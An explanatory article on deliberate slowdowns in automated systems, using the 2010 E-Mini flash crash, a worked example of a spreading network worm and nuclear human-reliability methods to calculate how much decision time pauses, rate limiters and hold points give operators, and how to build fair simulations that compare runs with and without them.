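# Simulating deliberate slowdowns that give people time to intervene in automated systems

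## Why automated systems are slowed down on purpose

A deliberate slowdown is a pause, speed limit or required stop placed on an automated process, usually because the process can go wrong faster than people can react. Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall too far too fast. Banks cap the cash a machine will pay out in a day. Software companies often send an update to a small share of machines and wait before sending it to the rest. These rules exist for emergencies, which are rare and never happen in quite the same way twice, so researchers rely heavily on simulations to study the rules.

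### The pause of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 US share prices fell steeply within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, which traders now call a flash crash. Much of the disruption involved the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Five days later the chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, described the timing to Congress. According to *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the House of Representatives* (Gensler, 2010), the E-Mini fell 58.25 points, or 5.2 per cent, between 2:40 pm and 2:45:28 pm, reaching 1,056. CME's system then stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. After the pause the price began to rise, and by 2:50 pm the broad share indices were near their 2:30 pm levels.

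CME's software triggered the pause automatically. Many traders leave stop orders with an exchange, and each one becomes an order to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. If enough stop orders are set at nearby prices, each sale pushes the price low enough to trigger the next, and the price keeps falling without anyone making a new decision. The software looked for such chains among the waiting orders. When a chain could have moved the price by more than a set amount, the software paused trading for five to ten seconds (five in the E-Mini) so that new orders could come in.

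The staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share markets, published the official account in September 2010. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* traces how one institution's algorithmic order hit the E-Mini and how the E-Mini's fall then spread to many shares and exchange-traded funds. It also describes how many high-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, shut down amid the extreme prices and faulty data, and stayed down until senior staff had reviewed the situation and reset them by hand.

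CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, stated that the five-second pause had let traders enter, change and cancel orders, and that this had ultimately led to the rally. CME had built the mechanism and had reason to praise it, but the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011), a panel of academics, former regulators and industry figures, also judged that the pause had "worked effectively" because it gave electronic buy orders time to arrive.

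There are reasons to be careful with that verdict. The pause covered only one of several markets that move together. Gensler reported, from the exchanges' preliminary findings, that a large fund tracking the same index lost about another 1 per cent after the E-Mini had turned. He also described an unnamed trader who was using the E-Mini as a hedge and entered only sell orders from about 2:32 to 2:51. This trader kept selling after the five-second pause, even as the price recovered. Nobody can tell from a single afternoon whether the price would have turned without the pause.

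### What a person can do in five seconds

According to Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need at least about one second to notice a cue and physically react. So a trader already watching the E-Mini could have seen the pause and pressed a key before it ended. But finding out why the index had lost 5 per cent, ruling out real news, and getting a superior to approve a large purchase would have taken far longer.

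Programs therefore probably placed most of the orders that arrived in those five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, a slide presentation on high-frequency trading in the E-Mini, reports that in the three trading days before the crash, high-frequency traders traded in the direction of a price movement for the first five seconds and against it after ten. It is far from certain that the same programs behaved this way on 6 May, because so many had switched themselves off. If they did, a few seconds could matter a great deal to the price without any person making a decision.

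A slowdown can serve two purposes. It can let a harmful process die down by itself, as when a chain of forced sales ends because buyers' programs have had time to post new bids. It can also give a person time to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and act. Only the second purpose requires a person, and the pause must then last long enough for that person to do all three. A calmer price at the end of the pause is not evidence that anyone made a decision.

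People who write about these rules often blur the difference between pausing to steady a market and pausing to give people time to think. After the 2010 crash, Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. He wanted them to restore order and liquidity (a ready supply of people or programs willing to trade), although the phrase suggests a person collecting their thoughts. CME made a similar case eight years later, when its equity futures dropped at the start of an overnight session. According to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018), the exchange imposed several ten-second pauses, accepted orders that named a price, and rejected orders that demanded immediate execution. It said the pauses let participants enter the market and so prevented harder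 moves. This claim about prices may well be true, but it doesn't address whether anyone had time to think.

Members of the Advisory Committee worried that five seconds would be too short if real news were driving the fall, and that one pause might follow another with "no opportunity for anything but electronic algorithmic responses". They asked the regulator and the exchanges to consider a second, longer pause for cases where the first five seconds brought in no buyers. Individual shares already had a longer pause. If a share's price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, all markets paused trading in it for at least five minutes, partly so that traders could evaluate what had happened and correct typing errors.

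The Committee, however, thought the market-wide halts of the time were needlessly long for electronic markets and feared that they might add to uncertainty. Trading stopped for an hour if the Dow Jones index fell 10 per cent before 2 pm, and for half an hour if it did so between 2:00 and 2:30. A 10 per cent fall after 2:30 brought no halt, so the rule could not have helped at 2:45 on 6 May. The lengths of the halts partly reflected how long the New York Stock Exchange had once needed to reopen. The Committee suggested an initial halt as short as ten minutes.

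Some events are too fast for any human response. Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8 per cent in which the price ticked at least ten times in one direction without ticking back, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, and two of the examples they illustrated lasted 25 milliseconds each. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared such events across different years and found that a shortage of liquidity was the main cause. A slowdown that a person has to switch on would come too late. Only an automatic rule can act in time, and even then the first move is over before a person can intervene, so they can influence only what happens next.

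### Five ways to slow a process down

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops a process automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. A household circuit breaker cuts the current when a faulty kettle draws too much. In markets, the quantity is usually a price change. For example, CME's Velocity Logic briefly suspends order matching when a price moves a set number of ticks (the smallest steps in which it can change) within a set time, according to CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic*. Topstep Brokerage puts the typical suspension at two to ten seconds.

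A market circuit breaker usually triggers a trading halt, a period in which an exchange accepts or executes no trades. An auctioneer does much the same when she stops the bidding to ask whether someone meant a wild bid. A related measure, the price limit, lets trading continue but keeps orders within a band around a reference price. In May 2010, the E-Mini's band extended 12 points, roughly 1 per cent, either side of the last trade.

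A rate limiter caps how many actions a system may take in a given time. The daily limit on a bank card is one example. A thief with the card and its PIN can still take money, but the owner has until the next day to notice and ring the bank before the thief can take more. Limiting only the size of each action doesn't give people this time. CME refused any single E-Mini order above 2,000 contracts, worth about $110 million at the time, but such a cap does not by itself stop a seller from sending another order straight afterwards.

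A hold point is a stage that a process may not pass until a person approves it or a set time has elapsed. On a building site, for example, the plasterer may not close up a wall until an inspector has looked at the wiring. Hold points suit processes with natural stages. The delay comes before the harm, whereas a circuit breaker trips only after something has visibly gone wrong.

Staged automation gives a system authority, or takes it back, in steps. Herrmann (2026) describes such steps for car parking in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*. In an ordinary car, the driver judges and corrects the steering every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With automatic parking, the driver picks the space and starts the manoeuvre, and the car does the rest. With a fully autonomous car, the driver walks away and the car finds its own space. A carmaker would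 be staging the automation if it granted these powers one at a time and could withdraw the last one without withdrawing them all.

### Interruptions and emergency stops

Herrmann uses the same car to distinguish a temporary interruption from an emergency stop. A driver who sees small children coming pauses the automatic parking until they have passed, and then the car continues. An emergency stop would end the manoeuvre, and someone would have to start it again. For Herrmann, an intervention by definition expires after a set time or a certain event, and the automated system then takes over again. One advantage is that users cannot forget to switch the system back on.

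An interruption that ends automatically can run out before anyone has decided what to do. If the operator (the person who supervises the system) is still reading the logs when that happens, the process resumes with its fault intact. After an emergency stop, the process stays halted until someone restarts it. The people in charge can take as long as they need to decide, but everyone who depends on the process has to wait.

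Both kinds of pause occurred on 6 May 2010. The E-Mini's five-second pause ended automatically. The trading programs that had shut down needed senior staff to restart them, which gave each firm plenty of time to think and protected it from further losses. But those programs also stopped offering to buy when buyers were already scarce, which made the fall worse for everyone else.

### How a simulation reruns the afternoon

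Simulations let researchers run roughly the same afternoon with and without a pause, to see whether the pause helped. Market simulations are usually agent-based models, in which many decision-makers each follow their own rules and the behaviour of the whole emerges from their interactions. *The deeds of speed* (Kårvik, Noss and colleagues, 2018) describes a model by Bank of England staff with five kinds of agent. Two are market makers, who quote prices at which they will buy and sell but never start a trade. The other three start trades, for different reasons.

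The agents trade through an order book, the list of all unmatched offers to buy or sell. A limit order joins the list with a price and a quantity. A market order trades at once against the best offers on the list. Suppose the list has bids for 100 shares at £10.00, 100 at £9.90 and 100 at £9.00, and a market order arrives to sell 250. It uses up the first two bids and half of the third, so the last trade is at £9.00. The price has dropped 10 per cent although nobody has changed their opinion of the company. A pause before the last 50 shares are sold might let someone add a bid at £9.95.

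A simulation run plays the model through once from start to finish. Chance usually decides some of what happens, such as when a large order arrives, so a single run is weak evidence of what the slowdown does. Researchers run the model many times with the slowdown and many times without it, and compare the results.

Runs without the slowdown matter because they show whether the price would have recovered anyway. Johnson and colleagues built a simple agent-based model in which each agent watches the last few price moves and uses whichever of its strategies has done best lately. With a memory of three moves, their formula allows 2<sup>3+1</sup> = 16 different strategies, so 100 agents average about six to a strategy and move in and out of the market in groups. The price in this model can crash and then rebound without a halt or a regulator. So a rebound that follows a pause, in a model or in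 Chicago, is weak evidence that the pause caused it.

A second trap is to treat time in such a model as time for a person to decide. In their simulated flash crashes, Kårvik and colleagues attribute the benefit of a halt to the chance it gives slower participants to see that the price is too low and to buy when trading resumes. But a slow participant in the model is a fixed rule that checks the market less often. Unlike a person, it doesn't misread the screen or wait for a colleague to call back. The simulation measured prices, so applying its results to the time people need for decisions is an interpretation that requires separate evidence.

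### Three questions for any slowdown

Whether a slowdown helps depends on whether the people involved have enough time between the first sign they could notice and the last moment at which acting still prevents the harm. A five-minute halt can add much less than five minutes to that time.

A drawback of the five-minute pauses for single shares was that they blocked all trading, even when willing buyers had already come back. The Advisory Committee noted several pauses that were each set off by a single mistaken trade. These were false triggers, activations when no intervention was needed, and every one delayed people who had done nothing wrong.

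Traders, attackers and operators all learn that a slowdown exists, and their adaptations can reduce the time it gives people to intervene. A simulation whose agents behave the same with and without the slowdown will miss this effect. In markets, traders can read the rules in advance. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the thresholds for S&P 500 futures as falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent, so a trader who fears being locked in at 7 per cent can try to get out at 6.

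## Calculating how much decision time a slowdown buys

Suppose a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, gets into a company's network. The first alarm sounds when 10 machines are infected. The number of infected machines doubles every minute, and once it reaches 320, the company can't restore its machines from backups before the next working day. The operator can stop the worm by disconnecting the network, but first she has to check that the alarm is real and get permission to cut everybody off. Going from 10 to 320 takes five doublings, so she has five minutes.

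The time available, A, runs from the first sign a person could notice to the last moment at which acting still prevents the stated harm. The time required, R, is how long people take to notice, diagnose, decide and act. The operator is in time if R ≤ A. Because R varies between operators, and the same operator may be slower when the situation is confusing, we calculate the probability of a timely intervention, P(R ≤ A).

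Researchers can get A by simulating the worm. The simulation counts infected machines, and whoever runs it decides which count is harmful (here 320) and notes when the worm reaches it. To get R, researchers have to time real people, as nuclear engineers have done since at least the 1980s.

### How nuclear engineers compare the two times

Human reliability analysts estimate how often people, such as the crew of a nuclear plant, will fail at a task. According to *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009), some aircraft and train accidents leave only seconds, too little time for anyone to respond successfully. Accidents at most light-water reactors, the common type cooled by ordinary water, leave minutes to hours. A crew with that much time may or may not respond successfully, so its chance of success is worth estimating.

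Early analysts drew time-reliability curves, which plot the chance that a crew has not yet responded against the time since the event began. *Simulation and Non Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches*, a 2014 review from Idaho National Laboratory, describes two methods that use them. In the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), the chance of a correct diagnosis starts at zero and approaches certainty as time passes. The timings came entirely from expert consensus, and the review calls them "highly speculative". The Human Cognitive Reliability method (HCR) is based on 1980s experiments with operators. It divides a response into recognising the problem, diagnosing it and recovering from it, and adjusts each part for the operators' experience, stress and the quality of their controls and displays.

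*A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) checked the model's predictions against timings from a full-scale plant simulator. The basic framework held up, but the results depended heavily on which type of behaviour the analyst assigned to the task, so two careful analysts could give the same crew quite different chances of responding in time.

Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have since developed a family of methods called IDHEAS. The NRC report *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* defines A as the time from the start of the event until acting no longer helps, minus the delay before the warning reaches the operators. R is the time needed to think and to carry out the action, and it lasts until the action has worked. If operators must cool a reactor by 250 °F at no more than 100 °F an hour, R is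 at least two and a half hours, however quickly they decide. For the operator facing the worm, R likewise includes the time between her order to disconnect and the removal of the last cable.

Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, give the chance of being too late as

P(R > A) = ∫ [1 − F<sub>R</sub>(t)] f<sub>A</sub>(t) dt

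where F<sub>R</sub>(t) is the chance that the crew has finished by time t, and f<sub>A</sub>(t) describes how likely each value of A is. For every possible deadline, the analyst takes the chance that the crew needs longer, weights it by how likely that deadline is, and adds up the results.

In one of their examples, half the crews finish within 20 minutes and 95 per cent within 24, while A has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. If both times follow the skewed lognormal curve described below, the crew is too late about once in 380 events. If the analyst replaces the whole range of A with its median of 30 minutes, the answer drops to about once in 8,000. The NRC guidance warns that a single value for A makes failure look too unlikely. (When the typical A is shorter than the typical R, the error runs the other way, because the analyst has left out the lucky cases with a late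 deadline.)

A simulation can also estimate the probability that people respond in time. Each run produces its own A, the researcher draws an R at random from the measured response times, and the share of runs with R ≤ A is the estimate. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, reports that analysts have little information on how much A varies, and suggests that simulations which follow an event as it unfolds may handle this variation better, since the operators' own actions change A. Drawing R at random assumes that it is unrelated to A. But a very fast worm may also set off a confusing number of alarms, so that diagnosis is slowest when the least time is available. In that case, the researcher should draw A and R together.

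The method also works outside reactors. For a confined-space scenario, NRC staff compared a bell curve of times required with a fixed 60 seconds available. The formula works equally well for a trading desk or a network, although response times measured on reactor crews may not apply there.

### A pause adds time

Suppose the company's switches automatically cut the links between machines for h minutes. If the worm can't spread during the pause, the deadline comes h minutes later and the time available becomes A + h. A 15-minute pause extends five minutes to 20. The pause adds the same amount of time whenever it begins before the deadline. A pause that starts in the sixth minute adds nothing, because 320 machines already have the worm.

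A pause gives people less extra time if it stops only part of the harm. Suppose a 15-minute pause starts after one minute, but some machines can still reach each other over the office wireless network, and the worm keeps spreading at a fifth of its normal speed. It makes three minutes' worth of progress during the pause, so the pause gains 12 minutes. If it spread at half speed, it would reach 320 machines eight minutes into the pause. The operator would then have nine minutes in all, only four more than without the pause. The E-Mini's five-second pause didn't stop trading in the large fund that tracked the same index, so anyone trying to prevent losses there gained less than five seconds, and possibly none.

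The pause can be the first sign of trouble. If the cut-off trips when five machines have the worm and alerts the operator, she starts responding a minute earlier than she would have with the ordinary alarm, so a 15-minute pause gives her 16 extra minutes.

### A rate limiter multiplies time

A rate limiter on the network caps how many other machines each machine may contact in a minute. Its effect on A follows from the way the worm grows. If D<sub>0</sub> machines have the worm at the first alarm and it grows at rate g, then after t minutes the number is

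D(t) = D<sub>0</sub> e<sup>gt</sup>

Setting this equal to the harmful level D<sub>max</sub> and taking logarithms gives the time available:

A = ln(D<sub>max</sub>/D<sub>0</sub>) / g

Doubling every minute means g = ln 2, or about 0.69 per minute, so A = ln(320/10)/0.69 = 5 minutes, as before. Since g is in the denominator, cutting it to a tenth makes A ten times as long, or 50 minutes. This assumes the limiter works from the first alarm and covers every machine. The gain is much smaller if some machines are not covered. If the limiter starts three minutes late, only the remaining two minutes are stretched tenfold, and A is 3 + 20 = 23 minutes.

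The other two quantities have surprisingly little effect because they appear inside a logarithm. At the worm's full speed, backups that could cope with 3,200 machines instead of 320 would add only 3.3 minutes, as would an alarm that sounded at one infected machine instead of ten. With the limiter on, either improvement would add 33 minutes, so early detection and rate limiting are much more effective in combination.

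Whether a pause or a limiter gives more time depends on how fast the original process was. A tenfold limiter turns six seconds into one minute, which is still too short to get anyone's permission. A 15-minute pause turns six seconds into 15 minutes and six seconds, provided it can start within those six seconds. The two give the same A when the original time is 100 seconds, and the limiter gives more for slower processes.

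### A hold point turns the deadline into a wait

Suppose the company is sending out a software update. It installs the update on one machine first, and on the rest only when an engineer approves. If the update is faulty, the fault stays on one machine for as long as the engineer takes to decide. A therefore has no upper limit, and P(R ≤ A) is 100 per cent so long as she eventually looks at the update, though she may still make the wrong decision.

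With the hold point, a slow response no longer misses a deadline, but it still delays everyone waiting for a good update. The company now has to consider the average of R, including the occasional long response when an engineer is away at lunch.

A hold point removes the engineer's deadline only if two conditions are met. First, the process must stay paused until someone releases it. A hold point that opens by itself after an hour just adds an hour to the time available. Second, waiting must be safe. If the paused update fixes a security hole that attackers are already using, the delay itself does harm, and the engineer has a deadline again.

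### A worked example

Suppose R for the worm follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 10 minutes, so the logarithm of R follows a bell curve. An operator is then as likely to take more than 20 minutes as less than 5. Most responses cluster around 10 minutes, and a few take much longer.

The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, sets how widely the times spread. With σ = 0.8, about two thirds of responses take between 4.5 and 22 minutes, and one in twenty takes more than 37. For a median m, the chance of being in time is

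P(R ≤ A) = Φ( ln(A/m) / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which spreadsheets have built in. With five minutes available, ln(5/10)/0.8 is −0.87, and Φ(−0.87) is 0.19. The operator has about a 19 per cent chance of stopping the worm in time. A 15-minute pause brings A to 20 minutes and the chance to 81 per cent. A second pause of the same length brings it to 94 per cent, and a third to 98.

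The second pause is as long as the first but adds far fewer timely responses, because a pause helps only with responses that would miss the old deadline but meet the new one. Well over half of all responses take between five and 20 minutes, while only about 13% take between 20 and 35.

With these figures, each extra minute adds more to the chance than the last until A reaches about 5.3 minutes, after which each adds less. If the worm left only one minute, the chance would be 0.2 per cent. A second minute would raise it by two percentage points and a third by more than four. A very short pause in a very fast event may therefore do almost nothing to help a person decide. For example, adding five seconds to one minute raises the chance from 0.20 to 0.27 per cent.

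The lognormal shape has decent support, but the σ of 0.8 is less certain. When Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compared several curves with operators' completion times, the lognormal fitted best, and the NRC guidance recommends it for R. The guidance also suggests a σ of 0.28 for actions inside a control room, which puts the 95th percentile at only 1.6 times the median. However, reactor crews train for emergencies and follow written procedures, and the guidance warns that times outside the control room could vary more.

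Times can vary much more widely, even inside the control room. Chang reports that in the same 1980s experiments the 95th percentile could reach six times the median, with the widest spreads in short tasks, such as those under 20 minutes. For long tasks, twice the median seems a reasonable bound. Some of the slow crews had started with the wrong procedure and then corrected themselves. IDHEAS counts such mistakes separately, as thinking errors, but the distinction matters little to a company whose backups have run out.

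The following table keeps the median at 10 minutes and changes only the spread.

| Time available | σ = 0.28 (95% respond within 16 minutes) | σ = 0.8 (within 37 minutes) | σ = 1.09 (within 60 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.7% | 19% | 26% |
| 20 minutes | 99.3% | 81% | 74% |
| 35 minutes | over 99.9% | 94% | 87% |
| 50 minutes | over 99.9% | 98% | 93% |

For a well-drilled crew, one 15-minute pause turns almost certain failure into almost certain success, and a second pause adds almost nothing. For a team with the widest spread of R, the first pause helps less and the second is still worthwhile, so choosing the length of a pause without knowing that spread is mostly guesswork.

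### Why the average response time misleads

The mean of R in this example is 13.8 minutes, well above the median of 10, because a few very long responses pull it up. If a manager relied on the mean and set up a slowdown that gave operators exactly 15 minutes, over a minute more than the mean, 31 per cent of responses would still be late.

Two teams with the same mean response time can also have very different chances of finishing in time. If both average 13.8 minutes, but one has a σ of 0.28 and the other 0.8, the first finishes within 20 minutes 93 per cent of the time and the second 81 per cent. With only five minutes available, the more erratic second team does better, finishing in about a fifth of cases, while the first almost never finishes.

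Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) point out in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* that analysts have typically used a single figure for the time required, such as the mean, the maximum or the 95th percentile, which can mask the risk from differences between crews and conditions. The software that comes with IDHEAS-ECA doesn't let users enter a single number for R.

Analysts can get a usable distribution from two figures, though. In an example from the NRC guidance, about half the crews can get a portable generator working within 30 minutes and about 95 per cent within 40, which is enough to determine a lognormal curve. When several people must act in turn, each step needs its own curve. *Time uncertainty analysis method for level 2 human reliability analysis* (Suh, Kim and Park, 2021) uses sums of lognormal distributions for severe reactor accidents. For the worm,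 the sum would include the time the operator takes to diagnose the problem and the time she waits for her manager to answer the phone.

Such estimates are probably too low, because research that the NRC cites in IDHEAS-G shows that people mostly underestimate how long tasks take. If the true median were 15 minutes instead of 10, the chance of stopping the worm within 20 minutes would fall from 81 per cent to 64.

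### When the trigger is late or information is missing

The worked example assumed that the pause always starts before the deadline. Suppose instead that it starts too late to matter in one event out of four. The chance of a timely response is then 0.75 × 81% + 0.25 × 19%, or about 65 per cent. Even an endless pause would raise this only to 80 per cent, because in a quarter of events the operator would still have only her original five minutes. Triggering the pause earlier could improve the chance further, but would also cause more false triggers.

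A late alarm is a different fault, because the slowdown may work perfectly while nobody knows there is anything to decide. Suppose the alarm sounds at 160 infected machines instead of 10, which leaves one doubling before the harm. With a 15-minute pause after the alarm, the operator has 16 minutes and a 72 per cent chance of deciding in time. With the tenfold limiter, she has ten minutes and a 50 per cent chance, although the limiter gave her more time than the pause when the alarm was early. The limiter stretches the time before and after the alarm by the same factor, but the operator can use only the time after it.

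A slowdown can also take away information that the operator needs. A trading halt stops the stream of trade prices, and cutting the links between machines may also cut off the monitoring software, leaving the operator with a frozen screen. At the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, a relief valve stuck open. According to Forester and colleagues, the valve's indicator light showed the signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's position, and the operators misunderstood the state of the plant. More time with the same light would not necessarily have helped them.

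IDHEAS has a way to include this. Analysts estimate separately the chance P<sub>t</sub> that the crew runs out of time and the chance P<sub>c</sub> that it makes a mistake despite having enough. The chance of success is then

(1 − P<sub>t</sub>) × (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)

Suppose the operator normally makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time. Without a pause, her chance of success is 0.19 × 0.95, or 18 per cent. A pause that leaves all her information intact raises that chance to 77 per cent. If the pause hides so much that she decides wrongly half the time, her chance of success is 40 per cent. If it raises her chance of a wrong decision above about 77 per cent, she would do better without it. These error rates are invented, but very high rates are possible. The NRC staff found in the research literature that missing or wrong information alone can raise the chance of error from a minimal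 value to 100 per cent.

NRC cites experiments in which having far more time than a task needed had no effect on error rates, though the extra time can give people a chance to catch and undo a mistake. Time pressure, however, can affect error rates, and IDHEAS includes it in P<sub>c</sub>. So a pause might reduce mistakes by making the operator feel less rushed, or increase them if she has to watch a countdown.

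### Gross gain and usable time gained

The gross gain is the increase in A. The usable gain is the gross gain minus any increase in R that the slowdown causes. If a 15-minute pause also cuts off the monitoring software, and the operator spends four minutes phoning offices for information her screen would have shown, the usable gain is 11 minutes. Her chance of acting in time is 72 per cent instead of 81.

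An unexplained slowdown can use up more time than that, since the operator has to work out why everything has stopped as well as what originally went wrong. INL notes that THERP adds ten minutes to the diagnosis of a second abnormal event. THERP's figures are expert guesses and were not made for automatic pauses. But if the pause did take up ten minutes of the operator's time, its usable gain would be five minutes and her chance would be 50 per cent. An on-screen message explaining what had tripped and why might save her most of those ten minutes.

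The usable gain can be negative. A five-second pause could easily use up more time than it adds if it triggers a page of new alarms that someone must read and dismiss. The response time R may also rise because operators who know they have longer may respond more slowly. A simulation that measures only the longer deadline gives the gross gain, which is an upper limit on the usable gain unless the slowdown also makes people respond faster.

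## Setting up a fair comparison with and without the slowdown

In the worm example, a formula gave the time available. Most failures don't follow such a simple formula, so researchers have to simulate them. Comparing runs with and without the slowdown is fair only if nothing else differs between the two sets.

### Reproduce the failure first

The model should fail at a realistic speed before any slowdown is added. Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues (2024), in *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis*, built a simulated E-Mini market with 140 traders. Thirty are fundamental traders, who buy when the price is below an estimate of the contract's true value and sell when it is above. Sixty follow recent price trends, 30 trade at random, and 20 are market makers. A market maker whose holdings reach a set limit sells them off and then stays out of the market for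 20 minutes.

Gao and colleagues first matched their simulation to ordinary trading. Real prices show well-known regularities. For example, very large moves are more common than a bell curve would predict, and turbulent periods cluster together. The team adjusted seven settings until the simulated prices resembled those of 3 to 6 May 2010 on four measures of these regularities, leaving out the afternoon of the crash.

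They then reshuffled blocks of the real record to estimate how much a trading day might vary by chance, and counted the simulated runs that fell within the range covering 95 per cent of the reshuffled days. The share was 62 per cent for 6 May and only 8 per cent for 5 May, though even the 8 per cent counts as a pass because the conventional cut-off is 5 per cent. For 3 May, no run had price swings of a realistic size. So the model imitates the market decently on some days but poorly on others.

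The team produced the crash by adding a large seller who starts at 2:30 pm and sells 120,000 contracts, at a pace of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume. At 2:40:50 many market makers reach their limits and start selling, largely to one another. The price falls by more than 4 per cent in the next 90 seconds, stays low for about a minute, and then recovers.

Gao and colleagues tuned the seller, the market makers' limit and the fundamental traders' speed to get a realistic crash, so the similarity between the simulated and real prices is weaker evidence that the model is realistic than details they didn't tune. One such detail is that offers to buy disappeared completely for about half a minute in the simulation, much as liquidity had dried up in the real market.

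It also helps to check that the other settings stayed the same. Gao and colleagues say they kept the values fitted to the morning of 6 May, but the setting for random traders is 0.0107 in their table of fitted values and 0.3403 in their list of settings for the crash.

The model has no exchange halt and its price still recovers, but this doesn't show that the real five-second pause was unnecessary. The fundamental traders' "true value" comes from a statistical smoother applied to the whole day's real prices. A smoother uses later prices as well as earlier ones, so the true value during the crash is partly based on the rebound that followed the real pause. Anyone who used this model to test a halt would need a true value that doesn't depend on what happened after the crash began.

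### Decide what counts as a sign and a harm

Whoever builds the simulation also has to choose the first sign a person could notice and the last moment at which acting helps. Suppose an employee of the large seller can switch off the selling program, and the rough deadline is 2:42:20, when the price was lowest. If the first sign is the steep fall that begins at 2:40:50, she has 90 seconds. With the response times assumed for the worm (a median of 10 minutes and a σ of 0.8), her chance of acting in time is under 1 per cent.

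But the simulated price had already been slipping since 2:30. If she could have noticed that, she would have had more than 12 minutes and a 60 per cent chance. A 15-minute halt at the start of the steep fall would have given her a 73 per cent chance, so moving the first sign changes the result nearly as much as adding the halt. Researchers should therefore settle both definitions before they see any results, and report how other reasonable definitions change them.

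### Choose a clock that fits the pause and the person

A model with one-minute steps can't test a five-second pause, because nothing can happen between steps. Even one-second steps are rather coarse, since an error of one step would change the pause by a fifth.

Gao and colleagues used steps of 100 milliseconds, roughly the average gap between transaction messages from the exchange. A nine-hour trading day takes 324,000 steps. Steps of this length are short enough to simulate both a five-second pause, which lasts 50 steps, and a 15-minute halt, which lasts 9,000. They are too long to capture the 25-millisecond price moves that Johnson and colleagues found, which would start and finish within a single step. Shorter steps were possible but would have taken far more computing.

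The agents also need suitable timing. Each fundamental trader in this model acts at most once every ten seconds, and in the published pseudocode all 30 check the price at the same moment. A five-second pause would include one of these checks about half the time, so the simulated benefit could depend on when in the ten-second cycle the pause began. Staggering the traders' checks would remove this dependence.

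Some models jump from one event to the next instead of advancing in fixed time steps. This saves computing, but if the only events are orders or trades, the simulated clock stops whenever trading stops. A halt defined as "wait for the next 100 trades" would then never end. The solution is to make the end of the halt an event, along with each moment when a trader or supervisor looks at the screen. *EvoMarket* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) handles the midday break on Chinese exchanges similarly, by stopping order matching but keeping the clock running until the next session.

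The rules for handling orders during the halt also matter. Gao's fundamental traders place only market orders. If the simulated exchange rejects these during a pause, as CME did in 2018, the traders who should stabilize the price can't act until the pause ends. If the exchange queues the orders, they all trade at the reopening. Real exchanges differ on this. The exchanges' *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) reprints a notice that the exchange operator Cboe sent during a halt in March 2020. Three of Cboe's four stock exchanges accepted and queued new orders throughout, while the fourth refused orders in the securities it listed itself until five minutes before the end.

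### Run the same emergencies twice

Simulations use streams of random numbers to decide things like when a trader places an order. A starting number, the seed, determines the whole stream, so a researcher can use the same seed for runs with and without the halt to expose both to the same chance events. Zhong and colleagues designed their simulator for such comparisons, with matched seeds and the same input data in both runs.

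Suppose the depth of a crash varies between runs with a standard deviation s of 2 percentage points, and the researcher does n = 100 runs with a halt and 100 without. The standard error of the average difference is

√( 2s²(1 − r) / n )

where r is the correlation between the two runs in a pair. With unrelated seeds, r is zero and the error is 0.28 points. If matched seeds give a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.09. The researcher would need ten times as many unmatched runs to get the same precision.

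Using the same seed doesn't guarantee the same emergencies, though. In Gao's pseudocode, a market maker that has withdrawn uses no random numbers until it returns. If all the traders drew from a single stream, a halt that kept one market maker from withdrawing would shift every later number to a different trader, and the two runs would soon diverge. Giving each trader a separate stream, and tying each number to a particular moment, prevents this. The supervisor's response time should also be the same in both runs, except for any change the slowdown causes.

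The researcher then varies the threshold and the length of the halt. Three values of each make nine versions. With 200 seeds per version and 200 runs without a halt, there are 2,000 runs in total. Testing only two settings can be misleading. Gao and colleagues found that raising the market makers' limit made crashes worse up to about 8,000 contracts and milder after that. A researcher who tried one value on each side of that level might have concluded that the limit made no difference.

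The best of nine versions will probably look a little better than it is, because luck affects which one comes first. Rerunning the winner on new seeds gives a fairer estimate.

Researchers should then report the spread of the results. For each setting, Gao and colleagues gave the median crash with the 40th and 60th percentiles, a range that leaves out four in five runs. A regulator worried about disasters needs to see the worst tenth of runs. For human intervention, the main result should be the share of runs in which the person acts in time, with a margin of error.

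Runs in which the harm never happens have no deadline, and leaving them out of the average can make a helpful halt look harmful. Suppose that without a halt, five runs reach the harm after two minutes and five after 20, an average of 11. A five-minute halt delays the harm to seven minutes in the first five runs and prevents it in the others. Every run has improved, but the average time among runs that still reach the harm has fallen from 11 minutes to seven. Counting the runs without harm as successes avoids this mistake.

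### Compare the slowdown with other ways to spend the money

A fair comparison sets the slowdown against both doing nothing and other ways the company could spend the same money. An earlier alarm increases the time available, and more staff may reduce the time required. The table applies the worm example's formula to two worms, one that doubles every minute and one that doubles every three minutes.

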